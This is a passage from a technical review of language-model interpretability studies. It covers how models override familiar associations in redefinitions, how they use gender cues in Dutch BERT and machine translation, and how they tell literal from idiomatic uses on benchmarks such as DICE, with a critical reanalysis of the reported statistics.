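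Wang tested 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 176 redefinitions, each in four prompt formats. Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. The old association typically cut the odds of the defined answer over its rival by a factor of 4 to 15. The table's last column shows how much interference rose for each extra unit of the model's preference for the familiar word when no definition was given.

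| Redefinition | Example | Interference | Cases with a positive effect | Rise per unit of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | *small* means *big* | 1.16 | 70% | 0.03, not significant |
| Unrelated word | *doctor* means *forest* | 3.97 | 92% | 0.20 |
| Another sense or name | *jaguar* means *car* | 2.66 | 86% | 0.15 |
| Technical term | *thread* means *process* | 2.54 | 84% | 0.19 |

In the last three groups, stronger associations interfered more, which is good evidence that the associations caused the interference. The groups are harder to compare with each other, because the prompts about opposites required a synonym instead of a related word, and some redefinitions in the third group hardly conflict with ordinary use. For example, one item defines *Python* as *programming*, a meaning that must be at least as familiar to these models as the snake.

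Across all the models, Wang found less interference in instruction-tuned versions after controlling for other factors. In the separate scores, instruction tuning lowered interference by 0.4 to 1.0 in all three pairs of models with 7 or 9 billion parameters, but raised it in both pairs with 1.5 or 2 billion.

Wang then used activation patching, only on opposites and in five of the smaller models, to find which words in the prompt could undo the interference. Copying vectors from the neutral prompt at the defined word and at its later occurrence in the question restored 59 to 89 per cent of the lost preference, depending on the model. Also copying the vector at the new meaning, such as *big* in *small means big*, raised this to between 92 and 106 per cent. When that third vector came from a different item, the average preference in every model ended up below where it had started.

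The last result suggests that the answer depends heavily on what the model stores at the new meaning. However, a different item usually has a different answer, so the swap may have replaced *big* with another word. Wang notes that separating the word from its link to the definition would require donors with the same answer.

### A Dutch BERT and explicit gender cues

In the Dutch sentence *De vrouw is een loodgieter* (*The woman is a plumber*), the subject shows that the plumber is a woman. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) asked whether this cue overrides the association between plumbers and men in the vector for *loodgieter*. They trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words, so that they could follow the model's development.

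They trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of words such as *brother* and *sister*, which it did with over 92 per cent accuracy. They then used it to classify each profession's vector as male or female in 5,148 short sentences. The classification matched the subject's gender in 82.5 per cent of sentences that fit the stereotype and 43.7 per cent of those that went against it.

These averages mix two kinds of noun. Many Dutch professions have a general form, such as *verpleger* (*nurse*), and a female form, such as *verpleegster*. When the subject was female and the profession was dominated by men, the vector was on the female side 83 per cent of the time for female forms but only 9 per cent for general ones. The female ending is a lexical cue, so a static model with a separate vector for *verpleegster* could also succeed on the female forms. Only the general forms test whether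 the model uses context. The published accuracies can be used to calculate how often the vectors for these forms fell on the male side.

| General form of a profession | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 93% | 91% |
| Mostly women | 40% | 40% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman made almost no difference, so by this measure the vector reflected the profession's usual associations rather than the cue. The percentages wouldn't show whether a vector had moved towards the female side without crossing the boundary.

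The classifier also learned its boundary from words like *brother* and *sister*, but the model may record the gender of a sentence's subject in some other way. Klafka and Ettinger trained their classifiers directly on the neighbouring words and recovered the subject's gender from an English BERT about three quarters of the time. Klein and colleagues limit their conclusion to the vectors and the direction they tested. Their model learned from far less text than the original BERT and did not have to answer questions or translate, so the result isn't evidence about current large models.

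### Gender cues in larger translation models

*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tests larger models on 1,582 pairs of English sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In one pair, a cook makes soup for a housekeeper because *he* or *she* helped clean. Translations into Italian, Spanish, French and German normally have to mark the housekeeper's gender. The models process text from left to right, but they start translating only after the complete English sentence, so they can use a pronoun that follows the noun.

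A model passed a pair only if it got both translations right. The researchers also replaced the pronoun with a neutral one such as *they* to find the model's default. They then disabled the heads that attended most to the pronoun, never more than 3 per cent of the total, and counted how often a correct choice of gender flipped. The table gives the range over the four languages, except in the last two columns, which leave out German.

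| Model | Pairs passed | Masculine by default | Feminine choices flipped | Masculine choices flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 13–20% | 81–87% | Not tested | Not tested |
| TowerInstruct, built on Llama 2 | 33–47% | 73–78% | 74–79% | 4–10% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 10–24% | 84–87% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GemmaX2, built on Gemma 2 | 43–72% | 69–78% | 50–52% | 5–8% |
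| TowerPlus, built on Gemma 2 | 64–87% | 89–93% | 19–28% | About 1% |

Training for translation greatly improved the use of the pronoun but didn't remove the masculine default. TowerPlus passed the most pairs and also had the strongest default, so a model can have a strong default and still override it when the context requires. Disabling random heads had little effect in any of the models, which means that the selected heads helped carry the cue into the translation. Disabling the selected heads affected TowerPlus less than the other models, which suggests that it has other routes for the same information.

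Manna and colleagues interpret the difference between the last two columns as a correction mechanism, in which the models need an explicit cue to depart from the masculine. The figures for masculine choices could be low even if these heads use *he*, because a model that loses that cue falls back on its masculine default, which is usually the right answer anyway.

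## Idioms whose wording stays the same while the context changes

An idiom's familiar meaning can act as a default that the context has to override, like the masculine default in translation. Most English speakers take *kick the bucket* to mean *die*, but in a story about a farmer stumbling around a dark barn, it may just mean that his foot hit a bucket. If the idiom's wording stays fixed while the surrounding text changes, a model can't answer correctly every time just by recognising the phrase. Most of the tests below require the model to give an answer, whereas the noun-compound tests compared vectors and the test by Golan Hashiloni and colleagues ranked documents.

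### How older collections gave the answer away

Several datasets contain both literal and idiomatic uses of the same expressions, but the literal uses often change the wording of the expression. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, give the examples *The bucket was kicked by him* and *He kicked the tin bucket angrily*. *Kick the bucket* usually loses its idiomatic meaning in the passive or with an extra word, so a model can answer "literal" because of the passive or the word *tin*, without using the rest of the sentence.

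According to Mi and colleagues, most literal examples in MAGPIE contain changes like these. MAGPIE is the largest such collection in English, with 56,622 examples of 1,756 idioms. A model can use these changes in form to recognize literal examples, so a high score on MAGPIE doesn't show how well it uses context. Changes in form are still legitimate evidence about meaning, and some earlier systems relied on them deliberately.

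### How DICE keeps the form fixed

Mi and colleagues built DICE, a dataset in which each expression has the same form in its literal and idiomatic sentences. They began with 783 English expressions from earlier collections and asked GPT-4 to write three sentences using each one literally, with its wording unchanged. Four people with university training in linguistics checked the sentences. They accepted one in which an old locomotive *blows off steam*, but rejected one in which a detective finds a *smoking gun*, because the phrase could mean a weapon or a piece of evidence. Their agreement was close to perfect, at 0.95.

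The annotators accepted only 1,033 of the 2,349 sentences. They rejected 465 because GPT-4 had used the figurative meaning despite its instructions. Expressions such as *set eyes on* were dropped because the annotators saw no way to suppress the usual meaning. For the 402 expressions that remained, the researchers added 1,033 figurative sentences from existing collections, making 2,066 in all.

The literal and figurative sentences still differ in length, averaging 15.4 and 28.1 words, and GPT-4 wrote only the literal ones. A classifier trained on DICE could learn to tell the two apart by length or style, although a model that is only asked a question has no labelled examples to learn this from.

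The surrounding words can also act as lexical cues. One literal sentence about sanding *against the grain* mentions carpenters and wood, so a model could interpret the phrase correctly by adding up word associations.

### Accuracy and consistency

Mi and colleagues asked 13 models whether each expression was literal or figurative, and averaged the results over three wordings of the question. Accuracy is the share of sentences that a model classifies correctly. The researchers also calculated two stricter scores:

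lenient consistency = (expressions with all literal sentences right + expressions with all figurative sentences right) / (2 × number of expressions)

strict consistency = expressions with all sentences right / number of expressions

A model that used only the expression would give the same answer for every sentence containing it, so it would score 50 per cent on both accuracy and lenient consistency, and 0 on strict consistency. The table gives percentages for models given no worked examples, with lenient consistency split into its two halves.

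| Model | Accuracy | All figurative sentences right | All literal sentences right | Strict consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 88.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 76.9 | 77.9 | 48.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 69.6 | 93.2 | 24.5 | 21.8 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 58.3 | 85.4 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Flan-T5-Small, 80 million | 50.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

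Mi and colleagues also published separate accuracies for literal and figurative sentences, but these seem to be F1 scores. An F1 score for literal sentences combines the share of them that the model found with the share of its "literal" answers that were right. Flan-T5-Small classified every literal sentence correctly, yet its published literal accuracy is 66.7 per cent, which is the F1 score of a model that calls every sentence literal when only half are. The consistency scores are therefore a better guide to how a model does on each type of sentence.

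The researchers conclude that models prefer figurative interpretations. This is clearly true of Llama 2. Its larger version classified all the figurative sentences correctly for 93 per cent of expressions, but all the literal ones for only 25 per cent. GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1, both from 2024, did about equally well on figurative and literal sentences.

### Does the drop in consistency show shallow heuristics?

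Mi and colleagues interpret the large drop from accuracy to strict consistency as a sign that models rely on shallow heuristics. However, strict consistency would also drop if a model made its errors at random, because a single error makes the whole expression count as a failure. DICE has an average of 5.14 sentences per expression. If a model's errors were independent and its accuracy were p, then roughly

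expected strict consistency = p^5.14

This gives about 42 per cent for GPT-4o and 53 per cent for Llama 3.1. Their actual scores were higher, at 48.6 and 60.4 per cent, so the drop alone isn't evidence of shallow heuristics. The calculation is approximate because each expression has two to six sentences and accuracy varied with the wording of the question. Allowing for both would raise the estimates by about three percentage points at most.

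By the same calculation, a person who classified 97 per cent of the sentences correctly would have a strict consistency of about 86 per cent. Mi and colleagues report no human scores, so the actual gap between the models' scores and people's is unknown.

The actual scores probably exceed the estimates because errors cluster in certain expressions. A model might not have learned an idiom, or might strongly default to one answer for it regardless of context. Counting the expressions for which a model gave the same answer in every sentence would help identify such defaults.

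The prompt also affected the scores. GPT-4o's strict consistency had a standard deviation of almost 10 points across the three wordings. Strict consistency rose to 63.5 per cent when the prompt included a worked example showing *play with fire* used both ways. Mi and colleagues take the variation between wordings as further evidence against contextual understanding, but some of it may reflect how the models interpreted the instructions. The settings also let GPT-4o and the Llama models sometimes give a less probable answer, which makes repeated success less likely.

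Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, compared the probabilities that a model gave to each rating on a scale from literal to metaphorical, instead of having it write an answer. The sentences in each of his 30 pairs share key phrases, such as *hung in the air*, which describes words in one sentence and a banner in the other. On a five-point scale, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rated the figurative sentence higher in 95 per cent of pairs, while its instruction-tuned version did so in 67 per cent. On a nine-point scale, the figures were 70 and 68 per cent, so the apparent effect of instruction tuning depended almost entirely on the scale.

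### Frequent idioms and probable sentences

People find familiar idioms easier to understand, so Mi and colleagues checked whether models did better on frequent expressions. They counted each expression in a 52-billion-word collection of web text and fitted a straight line relating frequency to accuracy. In nine of the 13 models, accuracy showed no consistent relationship with frequency. Models tended to do better on the literal sentences of frequent expressions and worse on the figurative ones, but combining the two kinds of sentence obscured these opposite trends.

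The researchers suggest that models may default to the literal meaning of frequent expressions. But the counts include both literal and figurative uses, so the most frequent expressions may be those that people often use literally. A literal default would then reflect ordinary usage. Counting the two uses separately would show whether this explains the trend.

They also tested whether models did better on sentences that they found more probable. The log-likelihood of a sentence is

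log P(sentence) = sum over tokens of log p(token | earlier tokens)

Accuracy rose with likelihood in the smaller Llama models, especially on literal sentences, but the relationship was negative or negligible in the Flan-T5 models. The researchers lacked the resources to run this analysis on the largest Llama models.

The positive result may partly reflect sentence length. Each extra token lowers a sentence's log-likelihood, so short sentences usually score higher than long ones, even when their wording is no more natural. Short sentences may also be easier to classify. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens would largely separate these explanations.

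In a second paper, *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) made more detailed use of token probabilities to try to predict a model's errors before it answered. Their measures included how improbable each token was and how uncertain the model was about the next one. They calculated these for the whole sentence and for parts of it, such as the idiom and the words beside it, and trained classifiers on the results.

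The table compares the classifiers' best F1 scores for predicting errors on DICE with the scores from predicting that every answer is wrong. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy on DICE | Best F1 for predicting errors | F1 if every answer counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 83.7 | 28 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 76.3 | 43 | 38 |
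| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 69.8 | 50 | 46 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 56.1 | 80 | 61 |

The classifiers were clearly useful for the smallest of these models but no better than the trivial method for the most accurate one. This is weak evidence that the better models fail mainly on sentences to which they assign low probability. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen nearly matched GPT-4o's earlier accuracy, so by 2025 such accuracy no longer required a very large model.

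### Literal uses in 18 languages

In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (June 2026), Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues tested newer models on languages other than English. They collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, including Chinese, Russian, Tamil and Yoruba. For each idiom, native speakers wrote a figurative sentence and, where possible, a literal one. GPT-5 drafted matching three-turn dialogues and answer options, which native speakers revised or rewrote.

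The models received the sentence or dialogue and chose the phrase's meaning from four options: the correct figurative meaning, the correct literal meaning and a wrong version of each. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The literal items also included their context, so a low score on them is evidence that a model failed to use the context.

In a separate test, the models chose between the two correct meanings without context. The table shows percentages for four of the nine models, and its first column gives their default choices from this test.

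| Model | Chose figurative meaning without context | Figurative contexts right | Literal contexts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 96.4 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.4 | 90.9 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 78.7 | 84.7 | 52.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 48.9 | 50.8 | 64.4 |

High scores on figurative contexts are weak evidence of how a model uses context. When the researchers removed the context and asked for the figurative meaning, Gemini still chose correctly 95.0 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 89.3 per cent. When they included the context and asked what the phrase meant, the scores were less than two points higher.

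Literal contexts often failed to override the figurative default, but they still had a large effect. Gemini chose the literal meaning for about 10 per cent of idioms without context and for 51 per cent in literal contexts, a rise of about 40 points. The rise was about 31 points for GPT-5.2 and 13 for Mixtral. By this comparison, context changed Mixtral's answers the least of the four models, and its literal score was high mainly because it had no figurative default to begin with. Almheiri and colleagues instead suggest that the high score reflects greater sensitivity to context. The comparison between the two tests is rough, because the one without context had two options instead of four.

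The researchers also argue that a strong figurative default makes literal comprehension worse. But across all nine models, the published figures give a slightly positive correlation (about 0.19) between the strength of the default and literal accuracy. Weak models got many items wrong for other reasons, so comparing models isn't a good test of what the default does. A better test would be whether the idioms that a model interprets figuratively without context are the ones it gets wrong in literal contexts.

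A human test on a tenth of the idioms in nine languages suggests that most literal items were fair. Averaged over the languages, people scored 97 per cent on figurative items and 89 per cent on literal ones, while Gemini scored 95 and 59 per cent on the same items. The gap on literal items was largest in Russian, where people scored 98 per cent and Gemini 30 per cent.

A known weakness is that the researchers wrote the answer options for the dialogues, so the literal option didn't always fit the separate sentence. Japanese speakers scored 100 per cent on dialogues but 78 per cent on sentences. The mismatch affected people as well as models, so it probably explains only a small part of Gemini's 30-point gap on literal items. The human test didn't cover Chinese, which has the most idioms in the dataset.

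GPT-5.2 did worse on literal items in Chinese, Japanese and Russian (35 per cent) than in the languages with the least available text (59 per cent). It also got more of the figurative meanings right in the first group. A model that has learned an idiom's figurative meaning well may therefore be more likely to default to it when the context is literal. The gap could also arise because the idioms differ between languages.

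*IdiomX A Multilingual Benchmark for Idiom Understanding, Retrieval, and Interpretation* (2026) describes a RoBERTa classifier with a milder bias towards figurative answers. At least one of the classifier's confident errors may be a labelling mistake, since the dataset apparently labels a sentence beginning *At first blush, the committee's reputation* as "literal".

Almheiri and colleagues also tried to separate memory of an idiom from reasoning about its context. When they supplied the idiom's figurative meaning along with the context, GPT-5.2 scored 96.4 per cent and Gemini 98.0. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the prompt contained the answer. The test left out literal uses, where a model would have had to reject the supplied meaning.

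They then intervened in two smaller models. They calculated the average difference between the internal vectors for reasoning prompts and those for memory prompts, and added or subtracted a tenth of this difference at one layer. Both changes raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points at the best layer. Much of this gain may come from choosing the best layer after seeing the results, since opposite changes both helped and the researchers tried at least 15 layers.

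### How two interpretations compete inside a model

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang et al., 2025) traces where figurative and literal meanings arise inside the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The study used 245 idioms with plausible literal meanings, in sentences such as *He would kick the bucket because he was so*. Continuations like *old* and *sick* suggest that the model has interpreted the idiom figuratively, while *angry* and *mad* suggest a literal interpretation.

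To choose these words, they gave a larger Llama model two paraphrases, one with *die* and one with *kick the container*. They took the 20 words whose scores rose most with the first paraphrase and the 20 whose scores rose most with the second. They then calculated

F = sum of the probabilities of the 20 figurative words

L = sum of the probabilities of the 20 literal words

and measured how F and L changed when they altered part of the smaller model.

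The first intervention replaced one component's output at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences, which removes what the component contributes for that particular idiom. This generally lowered F and raised L in the first four layers, both for attention and for the feed-forward networks that process each position after attention. It had almost no effect in later layers. In layer 1 (counting from 0), the drop was much smaller for the paraphrases, which suggests that this layer does something specific to idioms.

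They selected 20 attention heads whose removal lowered F and raised L, then copied the outputs of these heads and the early feed-forward networks from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase. This raised F and lowered L, while copying randomly chosen components had almost no effect. Early layers therefore help produce the figurative meaning, as well as being necessary for it.

The researchers then traced how each meaning reaches the prediction. Information can go directly from the idiom to the final word, or through *because*, the first word after the idiom. They tested the second route by replacing the vector at *because* with one from a paraphrase. They isolated the direct route by replacing the vectors at the idiom and restoring the original information at *because*. The table gives average changes, using the largest reported effect where the researchers tested several layers.

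| Intervention | Change in F | Change in L |
|---|---|---|
| Remove attention output at the idiom, layer 1 | −0.30 | +0.16 |
| Copy idiom components into literal paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.29 |
| Put figurative paraphrase at *because* | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Put literal paraphrase at *because* | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Put figurative paraphrase on direct route | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Put literal paraphrase on direct route | −0.10 | +0.10 |

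Oh and colleagues conclude that the direct route favours the literal meaning and the route through *because* favours the figurative one. The evidence is better for the direct route, where removing the literal meaning lowered L by 0.25 but removing the figurative meaning lowered F by only 0.10. At *because*, the corresponding losses were almost equal (0.09 and 0.10). Both routes seem to carry both meanings. The other three models tested, with up to 8 billion parameters, showed similar preferences.

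The researchers also put a sentence before the idiom to make one meaning more likely. For *kick the bucket*, the figurative context mentions a man's rattling breath, and the literal one mentions a vending machine that ate his coins. Even after a literal context, removing the feed-forward output in layer 1 lowered F by 0.33, so the model was still producing some of the figurative meaning. Removing attention in layers 3 to 7 raised F and lowered L. This suggests that the early layers supply the familiar figurative meaning and attention in later layers helps correct it.

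Attention sets its weights by comparing a query from the current position with keys from the available positions. To test its role more directly, Oh and colleagues kept the idiom's queries but replaced the keys and value vectors with those from the opposite context. The predictions shifted towards the other meaning, mainly in layers 2 to 6, with an effect already in layer 0 when the original context was figurative. The words before the idiom therefore influence its interpretation from the earliest layers, as well as correcting it later.

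A context can also raise L without changing how the model interprets the idiom. In the vending machine example, someone who has just lost his coins is likely to be *angry* whatever *kick the bucket* means. Swapping the keys and values is better evidence, because it works through the idiom's own tokens.

The sizes of the effects are also doubtful, though their directions are easier to trust. In figurative contexts, removing early feed-forward output lowered F by as much as 0.62 on average. If F is a sum of probabilities, the probabilities of the 20 figurative words must have totalled at least 0.62 on average beforehand. That seems high for words chosen by how much their scores differed between two paraphrases, rather than by how probable they were.

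For the experiments with context, Oh and colleagues kept only the idioms where context had moved the model's predictions in the expected direction, so their results describe how these models use context when they succeed. Large models such as Gemini may fail on literal uses because later layers don't correct the familiar meaning enough, but testing this would require the same interventions on idioms that a model gets wrong.
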